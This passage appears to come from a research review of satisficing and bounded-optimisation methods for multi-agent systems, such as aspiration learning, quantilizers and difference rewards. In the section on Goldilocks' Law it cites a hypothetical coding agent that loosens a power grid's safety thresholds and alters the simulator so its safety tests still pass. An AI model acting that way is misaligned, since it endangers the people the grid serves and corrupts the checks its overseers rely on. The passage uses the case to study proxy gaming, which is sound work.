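However, every other matching pair of requests is also an equilibrium, including the pair in which both players ask for 2. According to the paper, relaxing optimisation can improve or worsen welfare relative to Nash equilibrium. A harmful case is easy to construct. If two agents do not affect each other and each chooses among actions worth 100, 40 and 39, maximisers reach a total of 200, while agents content with second best may reach only 80. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent has only two actions, so a model that lets agents accept the second best permits every outcome and gives no prediction.

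The main formal advantage of good-enough equilibria is that they usually exist. Suppose n agents have m actions each, and every agent's ranking of its actions is random. Each of the m<sup>n</sup> combinations of actions is a best response for every agent with probability 1/m<sup>n</sup>, so games have one pure Nash equilibrium on average. Some games have several and others have none. In large groups, about 63% of games have at least one. If one agent, no matter which, may play its second-best action, the average number of equilibria rises to n + 1 and the share of games without any falls to about e<sup>−(n+1)</sup>. If that agent must be chosen in advance, the improvement is smaller, and about 86% of games have an equilibrium.

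Agents can often find these equilibria by a simple procedure. At random times, an agent checks whether anything has changed since it last acted and, if so, picks one of its top k<sub>i</sub> actions. If every k<sub>i</sub> is at least 2 and the number of actions is bounded, this process reaches an equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of games with many agents. By contrast, maximising fishers never reach a stable outcome if they all adjust at once.

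If all 20 agents in a random game may play their second-best actions, the average number of equilibria is 2<sup>20</sup>, or more than a million. This leaves open which equilibrium the agents will reach and whether it will be a good one, even though the equilibria may be a tiny share of all possible combinations of actions. The paper leaves the choice among equilibria to future research. Real tasks are also not random games, although the paper proves that equilibria exist in games where the agents' rankings nearly agree with a common ordering of outcomes too. Nobody has yet tested the concept properly, because the games in existing experimental data sets offer too few actions.

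### Threshold goals in formal verification

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves whether a system has a given property. In this field, Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi (2023), in *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals*, use satisficing to study games that never end and in which agents discount later rewards. They argue that maximisers can ruin cooperation for tiny gains.

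To put numbers on their example, suppose each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Agent A moves first. It can take 1 at once, which leaves B with nothing, or hand control to B. At each later step, B can either collect a reward of 1 and stay in control, or stop and release 100 to A. If B maximises, it never stops, because another step always adds something. A therefore takes the 1. Suppose instead that B wants only a total of 0.9. Its rewards count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so after four steps it has 0.94. If B then stops, A's 100 is halved five times and counts for about 3.1. Both agents do better than when B maximises, and B has given up only 0.06 of what it could have collected.

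The level of B's threshold matters in this game too. If the threshold were 0.99, B would need seven steps to reach it, A's reward would shrink to about 0.39, and A would take the reward of 1 instead. The threshold also doesn't make B stop, because B is equally satisfied whether it leaves after four steps or stays forever. A can therefore hand over control safely only if it knows which B will do.

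Rajasekaran and colleagues also argue that threshold goals make equilibria easier to find. An automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, can read a sequence of rewards and check whether their discounted total reaches a threshold. The method requires the discount factor, the number by which a reward's value is divided at each step, to be a whole number such as 2. They use these automata to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which a chosen set of agents, and nobody else, reach their thresholds. The memory this takes grows at most polynomially with the size of the game's description, which puts the problem in the complexity class PSPACE. A straightforward use of earlier methods gives only the weaker bound NEXPTIME, the class of problems that an idealised machine can solve in exponential time by guessing a solution and checking it. Both are upper bounds for the worst case,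 so they do not show how fast a working program would be, and Rajasekaran and colleagues leave implementation to future work.

A single threshold treats every outcome above it alike, so the paper also lets an agent have several thresholds, say 5, 10 and 15, and try to pass as many as possible. If the thresholds cover the whole range of possible rewards and are at most ε apart, every equilibrium of the new game is an ε-equilibrium of the original. The paper does not prove the converse, so the original game may still have an ε-equilibrium even if a search finds no equilibrium with thresholds. Closer thresholds also make an agent behave more like a maximiser. If B had thresholds at both 0.9 and 0.99, it would stay for the extra steps and A would again refuse to hand over control.

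### Good enough without an aspiration level

The fishers' best target comes from calculating the group's optimum, which satisficing is supposed to avoid. *Satisficing Equilibria* (Stirling, Goodrich and Packard, 2002) makes the same objection to aspiration levels in general. A level that is too low gives up achievable performance and one that is too high rules out every option, but it is hard to set a good level without first finding out what is possible. In a group, what satisfies one agent may also depend on what satisfies another.

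They propose calling an option good enough if its benefits at least match its costs. An agent divides one unit of "selectability" among its options according to how well each achieves the goal, and one unit of "rejectability" according to how much each consumes. Option u is acceptable if

p<sub>S</sub>(u) ≥ b · p<sub>R</sub>(u),

where p<sub>S</sub> is selectability, p<sub>R</sub> is rejectability and b is a number called boldness, which is normally 1. The agent also drops any option if another is better on one count and no worse on the other. Since both sets of shares add up to 1, at least one option always passes the test when b is 1 or less.

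Because of that guarantee, the test can pass an option whose costs far exceed its benefits. Suppose two options have benefits of 1 and 2 and cost 100 each. The better option has two thirds of the total benefits and half of the total costs, so it passes, even though its cost is 50 times its benefit. An agent using the test would also need the option of doing nothing, or a separate check on absolute costs.

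For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stirling and colleagues link benefits to a shorter sentence for each prisoner and costs to a longer sentence for the pair. Their model describes the players' attitudes with α, the weight they place on rejecting mutual cooperation, and β, the weight they place on rejecting mutual defection. With b = 1, mutual cooperation is acceptable to the pair if β is at least α, and mutual defection is acceptable if β is at most 1/2. If α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, both outcomes are acceptable, so the players need a tie-breaker. When the players decide separately, each cooperates only if β exceeds (1 + α)/3, which is 0.4 here, so both defect.

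In another kind of conflict between the individual and group tests, two agents each have one acceptable option, but the combination of those options fails the joint test, with a selectability of 0.28 against a rejectability of 0.30. The combination passes if b is lowered to 0.93. Stirling and colleagues treat the necessary reduction in b as a measure of how far the agents have to compromise.

The framework lets a designer represent concern for others directly, which also makes it weak evidence for satisficing. The prisoners cooperate when they give enough weight to the pair's interests. The model changes whose interests their targets reflect as well as the standard for accepting an option, and maximisers who cared enough about the pair would cooperate too.

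### Limits on optimising an imperfect proxy

So far, each agent's metric has correctly measured that agent's own payoff. If the metric is only a proxy, Goodhart's law gives another reason to stop early, because the highest scores may come from gaming the metric.

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an agent based on this reasoning, called the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, such as the range of plans people ordinarily carry out. It ranks the plans by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common each plan is in the base distribution. No plan is more than 1/q times as likely to be picked as it was under the base distribution. For any harm measured on a non-negative scale, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

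Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 does damage of 1,000 and the rest do none, so the average damage is 0.1. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected damage is at most 1, even if the harmful plans have the highest scores. In that case, a maximiser would certainly choose a harmful plan and do damage of 1,000. The designer needs a base distribution in which harmful plans are rare, but does not need to know which plans they are. The same limit applies to brilliant plans, so the quantilizer picks a one-in-a-million plan with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

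The bound is much weaker for harm that several agents cause together. If four quantilizers with q = 0.1 choose independently, a combination of plans that is dangerous only when all four occur together can become 10,000 times as likely as it was under the base distributions, even though each agent makes its own plan at most 10 times as likely.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result that they call "Goldilocks' Law". Their agent starts from a baseline P<sub>0</sub>, an even mix of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It then chooses a mix of policies P that maximises

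λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P‖P<sub>0</sub>),

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far P departs from the baseline and λ is the pressure to optimise. The solution multiplies each policy's baseline probability by e<sup>λr</sup>, where r is its expected proxy reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose about 90% of baseline policies are worth 0 and score 0 on the proxy, about 10% are worth 1 and score 1, and one in a million is worth −100 but scores 2. The agent's expected value is about 0.1 at λ = 0 and rises to about 0.81 at λ = 4, because the agent now mostly chooses useful policies and still rarely chooses the harmful one. It falls to about −17 at λ = 10 and approaches −100 as λ grows further.

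If some baseline policies may turn out better than others, the theorem guarantees that some proxy and some λ above zero do better than the baseline, however tight the limit on the proxy's information about what the designer wants. A companion theorem gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises its proxy without restraint does catastrophically worse than the baseline, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined coding agent that runs a power grid and has to reduce the number of outages and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

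The companion theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one reveals nothing about another. An extension allows clusters of outcomes that share a value, but the clusters must still be independent of each other. People's preferences are probably more regular than that, so a proxy might need less information to be safe. Goldilocks' Law establishes that a suitable combination of proxy and λ exists, but it does not give the designer a way to find one or imply that every proxy has a helpful λ. Marklund and colleagues also accept that limits on an agent's capabilities restrict the good it can do.

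Developers already apply limits of this kind when they keep a language model close to its original version during later training, or stop the training early. Maier and colleagues, who also argue for a limit, point out that training almost never produces a model that fully satisfies its formal objective, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are finite. For the same reason, an agent trained on an objective with a built-in limit may not stop at that limit.

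A limit that protects against a bad proxy may not reduce spillovers. Suppose the four fishers become quantilizers with q = 0.1 and a uniform base distribution of use from 0 to 5. Each ranks the possible amounts by its own expected payoff and picks at random from the best tenth, which is a band 0.5 wide centred on its best reply to the others' average use. In equilibrium they still use 2 each on average, and expected welfare is about 15.9, slightly below the 16 that maximisers reach.

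## Simulations of agents that learn by aspiration level

In the fishing example, someone had to work out a good payoff target and give it to the agents. In aspiration learning, each agent sets its own target from the payoffs it has received. The agent does not need to know the rules of the game, the other agents' payoffs or even whether there are other agents. Most of the evidence comes from simulations of small games and from proofs about the same learning rules.

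### The learning rule

In each round, an agent goes through four steps:

1. It acts and receives a payoff.
2. It compares the payoff with its aspiration level.
3. If the payoff is at least as high as the aspiration level, it will repeat the action in the next round. Otherwise it switches to another action with some probability.
4. It moves its aspiration level towards the payoff it has just received.

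The usual formula for the last step is

new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × payoff,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9, an agent with an aspiration of 4 that receives 3 lowers its aspiration to 3.9. Researchers call λ the learning rate, although a higher λ makes the aspiration change more slowly.

In the first case, two agents with fixed aspirations repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each always switches its action when dissatisfied. As before, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0.

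| Aspiration of both agents | Start: both cooperate | Start: one defects | Start: both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Keep cooperating | Both defect from then on | Keep defecting |
| 2 | Keep cooperating | Both defect once, then cooperate | Cooperate from then on |
| 4 | Alternate | Alternate | Alternate |

With an aspiration of 2, two defectors are dissatisfied with their payoff of 1, so both switch to cooperation and keep cooperating. If only one agent defects, the cooperator gets 0 and switches, so both defect in the next round and cooperate from the round after that. Every starting point leads to mutual cooperation within two rounds.

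Agents with an aspiration of 0.5 are satisfied with the payoff of 1 from mutual defection, so they keep defecting. With an aspiration of 4, even the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation is not enough, so both agents switch to defecting, get only 1, and switch back. They average 2, although they could have had 3 in every round. Any aspiration above 1 and up to 3 leads to cooperation.

### Aspirations that move

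If aspirations follow recent payoffs, agents can recover from aspirations that are too high but not from ones that are too low. Suppose λ is 0.9 and both agents start by cooperating with an aspiration of 4. They alternate between cooperating and defecting for eight rounds while their aspirations fall below 3. In the ninth round they cooperate again, are satisfied with the payoff of 3, and keep cooperating. Two defectors who start with aspirations of 0.5 raise them towards their payoff of 1 but never past it, so they never stop defecting.

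Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, get around this problem with trembles, which are occasional random disturbances to the agents' aspirations. In their model, a dissatisfied agent switches actions with a probability that depends on how far its payoff fell short of its aspiration. They prove that both players eventually cooperate most of the time if aspirations change slowly enough and trembles are rare enough. The result covers the Prisoner's Dilemma and some games of coordination and common interest, all with two players and two actions each.

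Under the simpler rule with certain switching, a tremble can move two agents from defection to cooperation. Suppose both agents defect with aspirations of 1, λ is 0.9, and a tremble raises agent A's aspiration to 1.5. A switches to cooperating and gets 0, while B gets 5, which raises B's aspiration to 1.4. A goes back to defecting and both get 1, which now satisfies neither agent, so both switch and cooperate from then on. Trembles can also interrupt cooperation. If both agents are cooperating and a tremble raises A's aspiration from 3 to 3.5, A starts to defect, and the pair needs about 20 rounds to return to lasting cooperation.

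The theorem describes long-run behaviour, which may take many rounds to appear. If each agent trembles once in 10,000 rounds on average, two defectors will wait about 5,000 rounds for the first tremble.

Repeated meetings between the same two agents also matter. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, study a large population whose members get a new partner every period and share one aspiration level, such as the population's average payoff. Cooperation is only partial in this setting. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and has no reason to change. The cooperator gets 0 and may switch to defecting, but its next partner is someone else, so the switch does not hurt the original defector. With the payoffs used here and a switching rate proportional to the shortfall, the share of cooperators settles at about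 31% and the average payoff at about 1.8.

### More agents and more choices

Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the rule to larger games. Each of N agents has M units of a resource and decides how many to contribute to a group goal. If agent i contributes u<sub>i</sub> and the average contribution is ū, agent i receives

(ū − k u<sub>i</sub>) / (M(1 − k)),

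where k lies between 1/N and 1. Everyone gets 1 if all contribute everything, and 0 if nobody contributes. An agent that contributes one more unit raises the average by only 1/N and pays k, so contributing nothing is always best for the individual. With three agents, two units each and k = 0.5, an agent that alone contributes everything gets −1/3, and an agent that alone contributes nothing gets 4/3.

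A dissatisfied agent in this game picks its next contribution at random from all M + 1 possibilities. In the simulations with two agents, aspirations started between 1.5 and 2, and λ was 0.95 or 0.99. No outcome can satisfy either agent at first, so both choose at random while their aspirations gradually fall. Later, an agent may be satisfied with an outcome that exploits its partner, but the partner is dissatisfied and keeps changing its contribution, so the outcome does not last. Full contribution by both is usually the first outcome that satisfies them both, and once they reach it, they both keep contributing fully.

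Stimpson and Goodrich ran 500 games for each setting. Pairs of agents earned high average payoffs. These declined only slowly as the number of units rose to 20, because pairs that did not reach full contribution tended to settle close to it. Larger groups did much worse. With ten agents and a moderate number of units, the average payoff fell towards 0.5, the average they would get by always choosing at random.

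This is probably because agents have to find a good combination before their aspirations fall low enough for a worse one to satisfy them. If two agents each choose at random between two options, the chance that both contribute everything is 1 in 4 per round. For ten agents with six options each, the chance that all of them do so is about 1 in 60 million.

The main competing algorithm was Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates the long-term reward of each action and mostly picks the one with the highest estimate. Q-learners usually ended up contributing nothing. Crandall and Goodrich (2008) report in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* that Q-learners with only two options each cooperated 40% of the time in pairs, 35% in groups of three and 20% in groups of ten.

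Stimpson and Goodrich also tried agents that estimate how the others will act and favour the best reply. In this game, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by the same amount whatever the others do, so the estimates make no difference. With five agents, the average payoff was 0.5 when the agents ignored expected payoffs and 0.012 when they responded to them strongly.

This experiment comes close to testing the strong claim for satisficing, because every learner had the same metric and only the decision rule varied. But the satisficers were helped by starting with aspirations above 1, the payoff from full cooperation, and the experimenters had to know the payoffs to set those aspirations. Crandall and Goodrich reply that an agent can act at random for a while, note the payoffs it gets, and use a high one as its starting aspiration.

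The satisficers were also not compared with the strongest maximisers. Crandall and Goodrich list a more elaborate reinforcement learner, M-Qubed, that learns to cooperate in the same game and avoids exploitation. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, also cooperates and avoids exploitation. Both algorithms need to observe the other agents' actions, whereas the satisficers see only their own payoffs.

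*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested reinforcement learners cooperate because they value the future enough. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) confirms that two agents that adjust their strategies in small steps towards higher payoffs typically end up defecting against each other. However, populations of such agents can learn to cooperate if their members learn at different rates, and randomness in learning can have a similar effect. Agents therefore do not have to satisfice to cooperate in these games. The clearest advantage of aspiration learning is that it needs little information.

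### Selfish opponents

An agent with a fixed aspiration of 2 switches actions every round against a partner that always defects. It gets 1 and 0 in turn and averages 0.5, while the defector averages 3. A moving aspiration limits the loss. With λ at 0.9, an agent that begins by defecting with an aspiration of 2 alternates for 12 rounds. By then its aspiration has fallen below 1, so it settles on defecting and gets 1 every round.

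Stimpson and Goodrich prove a similar result for their larger game. A satisficer whose aspiration starts at 0 or higher, and whose companions never contribute, learns to contribute nothing with a probability of at least

1 − (M/(M + 1))<sup>T</sup>.

T is the number of rounds during which contributing nothing is the only choice that satisfies the agent, and it grows as λ approaches 1. With ten units, the guaranteed probability is about 60% at λ = 0.99 and more than 99.99% at λ = 0.999, but learning takes roughly ten times as long at the higher value.

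An opponent that adapts is more dangerous. Crandall and Goodrich describe a game in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Depending on what the opponent does, the satisficer gets 4 or −9 from action A and 3 or 2 from action B, so it can guarantee itself 2 by always choosing B. An opponent that knows the satisficer's aspiration can first hold the satisficer's payoffs down until it is satisfied with B, then let it earn 3 for a while, which raises its aspiration above 2. When the payoff drops back to 2, the satisficer is dissatisfied and starts to search, and the opponent inflicts the −9 as soon as the satisficer tries A.

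Crandall and Goodrich call this method pumping. It works because the aspiration follows recent payoffs more closely than it follows the long-term average. A higher λ reduces the loss in this game.

The opponent in that example knew everything about the satisficer. In a similar game with a third action, an algorithm called WoLF-PHC learned to exploit a satisficer with λ at 0.99 without access to its aspiration. WoLF-PHC extends Q-learning by changing its learning speed according to whether it seems to be winning. With λ at 0.999, the satisficer earned more than its guaranteed payoff of 2, though Crandall and Goodrich acknowledge that WoLF-PHC might have succeeded with other settings.

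They also propose a modified algorithm, SALT, that learns where to move its aspirations when it trembles. They prove that, with high probability, its long-run average payoff is close to or above the most it can guarantee itself by always playing the same action, whatever the other agents do. This guarantee is modest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where that amount is 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

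### Good outcomes that satisficers miss

Crandall and Goodrich judge cooperation by Pareto efficiency, which means that no other outcome would be better for everybody. They find that every two-player game has a range of aspirations from which satisficers can reach a nearly efficient outcome. Among random games with three players and two actions each, 2.62% had no such range when there were two possible payoffs, and 0.38% when there were ten.

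The agents' aspirations still have to enter that range. In one of Crandall and Goodrich's examples, one outcome is better for both agents than any other, but they can still fail to reach it. Each cell gives the row agent's payoff first.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 3 | 3, 0.5 | 3, 0 |
| **B** | 0.5, 3 | 4, 4 | 1.5, 3 |
| **C** | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |

Suppose both agents have aspirations of 2.5 and start at C and a. The row agent is satisfied and stays at C, while the column agent tries other actions until it finds c, which satisfies it. This leaves the row agent with 1, so it searches until it finds A. The column agent then gets 0 and searches until it finds a, and the row agent then searches until it returns to C. As long as their aspirations stay near 2.5, they repeat this cycle and never play B and b, which would give them 4 each. With aspirations of 3.5, only B and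 b would satisfy either agent, so both would search at random until they played that pair. Low aspirations can therefore hurt a group even when its members agree on the best outcome.

Pareto efficiency is also a weaker standard than social welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome where one player defects and the other cooperates is Pareto efficient because any change would hurt the defector, even though mutual cooperation gives a higher total payoff.

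### Reaching an equilibrium

*Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) examines whether agents that learn separately can reach an equilibrium at all in games where their actions affect the situation they face next. An agent counts as satisfied if no other policy would improve its result by more than ε, given what the others are doing. A satisficing path is a sequence of policy changes in which satisfied agents keep their policies and dissatisfied agents may switch to any other.

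Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that a satisficing path leads from any starting point to an ε-equilibrium in every two-player game, and in games with any number of players if the players are interchangeable. Their proof for interchangeable players builds a group of agents that share a policy. If the group is satisfied, a dissatisfied outsider copies its policy. If the group is dissatisfied, all its members copy an outsider. The group grows until the agents reach an equilibrium or are all dissatisfied, in which case they can jump to an equilibrium together. Real agents would not know where to jump, so the paper's learning algorithm lets dissatisfied agents search, sometimes at random. In games with interchangeable players, the algorithm reaches an ε-equilibrium with high probability.

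The theorem does not cover welfare, and the equilibrium may be bad for the group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with ε = 0, these agents can stop only at mutual defection, whereas agents with an aspiration of 2 would have stopped at mutual cooperation.

Patel Keval and Borkar (2024), in *Multiagent Q-learning with ‘satisficing’ criteria*, again use levels of performance as targets. Their method provably brings each agent's average cost into a region specified in advance as acceptable. As with the fishers' payoff targets, the collective result depends on whether that region was chosen well.

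### Choosing among strategies, and playing with people

The agents described so far choose single actions, so they cannot follow a plan such as cooperating until the partner defects. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) tested an algorithm called S++ that applies aspiration learning to whole strategies. It starts with a set of strategies computed from the description of the game. Some reward cooperation and punish defection, one secures a guaranteed payoff, and one is a reinforcement learner. S++ estimates the highest payoff each strategy could achieve and discards those that fall short of its aspiration. It then picks one of the rest by a satisficing rule, follows it for several rounds, and updates its aspiration.

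Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms in repeated two-player games with two actions per player, lasting 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. S++ ranked first or second on all six measures of success at every game length. "Win-stay, lose-shift", which in the Prisoner's Dilemma amounts to the rule with a fixed aspiration of 2, had an average rank of 17.6. It did well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but not consistently in other games, and it did not adapt to its partners.

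S++ owes part of its success to its strategies, several of which would be useful to a maximiser too. But Crandall and colleagues gave the same strategies to algorithms that chose among them in more conventional ways, and those algorithms formed profitable relationships in far fewer cases. This comparison is better evidence for the satisficing rule than S++'s overall ranking is.

S++ was less successful with people. In four games, pairs of a person and S++ cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues then built S#, a version that can exchange simple messages with its partner before each round. In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games with each other and with S# without knowing who their partner was. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. Without messages,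 S# often fails to establish cooperation with people, as a later article on human-robot cooperation also notes.

Two copies of S# that could exchange messages cooperated more reliably than any pair that included a person. Once they were cooperating, they seldom stopped, and they usually did what they had announced. Many people abandoned a cooperative pattern to try for more, which almost always lowered their own payoff. A satisficer that has met its aspiration has no reason to try for more. The study covered only two-player games with perfect information, so it does not address the problem that Stimpson and Goodrich found in larger groups.

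### Changing payoffs and neural networks

In most of these simulations, the same actions always bring the same payoffs. If payoffs vary at random, the basic rule can fail. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 or 4 with equal probability instead of always 3. Agents with an aspiration of 3 will then be dissatisfied half the time and will keep abandoning the outcome that is best for them.

*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025) proposes a more gradual rule. Each agent has a probability of choosing each action, and every payoff raises the probability of the action that produced it, but by less if the payoff falls short of the agent's aspiration. With a step size of 0.1, for example, a payoff of 3 raises an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.65 if the agent is satisfied, but might raise it only to 0.6 if the agent's aspiration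 is 4. A single bad payoff therefore doesn't make the agent switch. Chasparis analyses where this process settles when payoffs contain limited noise. He aims for it to reach Nash equilibria, so his results do not show that the rule helps agents cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A high λ makes agents harder to exploit, but it also makes them slow to reduce their aspirations when a lasting change in payoffs makes a good outcome unavailable. Suppose the best payoff two agents can share drops from 3 to 2, and they average 1.5 while they search. An aspiration of 3 then takes about ten rounds to fall to 2 if λ is 0.9, but about 1,100 rounds if λ is 0.999.

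Agents could adjust faster by sharing what they have learned. Sonota, Kamiya and colleagues (2018), in *Social reinforcement learning with shared reference satisficing*, proposed an algorithm in which agents share very little information. Sonota, Kamiya and Takahashi (2019), in *Social reinforcement learning with shared global aspiration for satisficing*, argue that agents cannot realistically pass on everything they know about the value of each action, so in this later version they share an aspiration level instead. Each agent then has a target but must still learn which actions reach it.

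This approach, called social satisficing, builds on risk-sensitive satisficing, a rule that *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) describes. The agent scores each action by multiplying the share of times it has tried the action by the difference between the action's average payoff and the aspiration level, then picks the action with the highest score. Suppose an agent has tried action A 80 times, with an average payoff of 0.5, and action B 20 times, with an average of 0.4. If its aspiration is 0.45, A scores 0.04 and B scores −0.01, so it stays with A. If its aspiration is 0.6, A scores −0.08 and B scores −0.04, so it explores B, although B's average payoff is lower.

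Sharing an aspiration is meant to speed up learning, but it could backfire when interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if all agents aspired to the highest payoff that any of them had received, one successful defection would set everyone's aspiration at 5, which two partners can never both reach.

Researchers have also combined aspirations with deep learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) applies a version of risk-sensitive satisficing to balancing a pole on a cart and to a navigation task with rewards that are easy or hard to reach. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes agents that aim for a given expected reward instead of the highest one. These agents showed promise in simple problems with a fixed set of options but fell short in more complex environments, where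 it was difficult to get the algorithm to settle. Both papers test single agents, so their results don't cover spillovers or exploitation. In a group of deep learners, the payoffs that each agent can attain would shift as the others learned, and a selfish opponent with a neural network might discover pumping more easily than WoLF-PHC did.

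## Simulations that change what each agent is rewarded for

An aspiration learner still judges results by its own payoff and differs from a maximiser only in when it stops searching. The designer of a software agent can also change the reward. Agents can keep maximising but be rewarded for what they add to the group, or they can receive a bounded reward, which stops growing, or falls, once the agent reaches a set level.

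### The difference reward

Let z be the list of all the agents' actions and G(z) the collective outcome. Agent i's difference reward is

D<sub>i</sub> = G(z) − G(z without i).

The second term is what the outcome would have been if agent i had done nothing and all the other agents had acted as they did. Agent i cannot change that term, so an action that raises D<sub>i</sub> raises G by the same amount.

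In the fishing example, G is X(10 − X). If the other three agents use Y in total and agent i uses x, its difference reward works out as

D<sub>i</sub> = x(10 − x − Y) − xY.

The first part is the agent's own payoff. The second part, xY, is the harm it does to the others, since each of their Y units earns x less. The reward peaks at x = 5 − Y, so total use settles at 5 and social welfare reaches 25, compared with 16 when each agent maximises its own payoff. The reward does not determine how the agents divide the 5 units. For example, one agent could use all 5 while the others use nothing, and none of them could raise its difference reward by changing its use alone.

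Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call this reward "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. They prove that an agent's reward is aligned with G if, for any fixed actions by the other agents, it rises whenever G rises. Giving every agent the group total, G, would also meet this condition, but subtracting the second term makes the reward easier to learn from.

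Suppose each of 100 agents adds either 1 or 0 to a group total, and 99 of them choose at random while the remaining agent tries to learn which choice is better. If that agent's reward is the group total, its own choice changes the reward by 1, while the other agents' choices typically make it vary by about 5. The agent needs about 400 rounds before the difference between its two choices is twice the standard error. With a difference reward, it receives exactly 1 or 0 depending on its own choice, so it needs only two rounds.

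The difference reward does not help agents choose between several good plans. In the two-worker example, workers who cannot predict each other's choice both still produce, as they do when they are rewarded for the team's output.

### Attendance at a bar

Wolpert and Tumer tested the difference reward on a version of the economist Brian Arthur's "El Farol bar problem". Each of 168 agents picks one night of the week to visit a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y·e<sup>−y/6</sup> to the group. The value is low when the bar is nearly empty, peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar gets crowded. Six visitors on each of the seven nights would add up to only 42 agents, so 168 is four times the ideal number.

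Each agent estimates the reward for each night and adjusts that estimate after every visit. It usually picks nights with high estimates and explores less over time. Wolpert and Tumer compared three rewards, first with only one night counting towards the collective outcome and then with all seven counting equally. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Reward | What each agent receives | Weeks to reach the best outcome, one night counts | Weeks to reach the best outcome, all nights count |
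|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | The value of its night divided by the number of visitors | Not reached | Not reached |
| Group total | The value of the whole week | 1,250 | 6,500 |
| Difference reward | The value of its night minus what that night would be worth with one visitor fewer | About 250 | Fewer than 220 |

With the equal-share reward, the collective outcome was poor and got worse as the agents learned. The formula suggests why. When all nights count, an agent's share is e<sup>−y/6</sup>, so it always gains by moving to a less crowded night. If all the agents do this, each night ends up with 24 visitors and the week is worth about 3.1. Choosing nights at random would give about 3.5 on average, because chance leaves some nights less crowded than others.

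The best arrangement, worth about 13.2, puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. An agent in that crowd has a difference reward of almost exactly zero and would get about −0.03 by moving to a night with six visitors, so it stays where it is. The arrangement scores well on the chosen measure of the collective outcome, but 132 of the 168 agents spend their evening in a bar too crowded to be worth anything. People would be less likely than software agents to accept this arrangement.

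All three rewards used the same learning procedure and settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of changing what each agent is rewarded for. When only one night counted, agents rewarded with the group total did well in small groups but found it harder to learn as the number of agents grew. Group size had much less effect on agents trained with the difference reward.

The bar is an easy case because an agent needs only the attendance on its own night to compute its difference reward. In a harder test that Wolpert and Tumer describe, routers passed packets of data through a network. The usual method has each router send its packets along the path it estimates to be fastest, regardless of the congestion this causes. Routers that learned from an approximate difference reward achieved significantly higher total throughput, even though they had imperfect information and the routers using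 the usual method had exact information about the fastest paths.

### Misjudging whom an agent affects

The difference reward works only if the agent cannot affect the term the designer subtracts. Wolpert and Tumer showed how it can fail by giving some agents two followers each, who always had to attend on the same night as their leader.

Suppose there are two nights, and followers always attend on the same night as their leader. The group's reward, G, is 1 if they all attend on night 1 and 0 if they all attend on night 0. The formula for G also gives 2 when the leader attends on night 0 and the followers on night 1, though this can never happen. A designer who doesn't know that the followers copy the leader rewards the leader with the actual G minus the G calculated with only the leader moved to night 0. The leader then receives 1 − 2 = −1 for picking night 1 and 0 for picking night 0, so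 it learns to pick night 0, which is worse for the group. If the designer moves the followers too in the calculation, the leader receives 1 for night 1 and 0 for night 0, and learns to pick night 1.

In simulations with values chosen to make this mistake as harmful as possible, the group reached the worst possible outcome when the designer left followers out of the set of agents their leaders were assumed to affect. Randomly guessing whom each agent affected was only slightly better. Wolpert and Tumer then had the system correct the guesses at week 500, using correlations in the agents' attendance, and the group quickly reached the best outcome. Correlation identified the right agents here because the followers copied their leaders exactly. In a real organisation, two people's results may be correlated because both depend on the same customers, even if neither person affects the other.

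### Exchanging suggestions instead of rewards

Computing a difference reward requires a measure of the whole group's result, which may depend on payoffs that the agents' owners want to keep private. Jin, Wei and Montana (2025), in *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, propose a method that leaves each agent's reward unchanged and does not reveal it to the others. Each agent learns what it would like the others to do and sends them suggested action probabilities. Each agent updates its policy using both its own return and the gap between its behaviour and the suggestions it receives.

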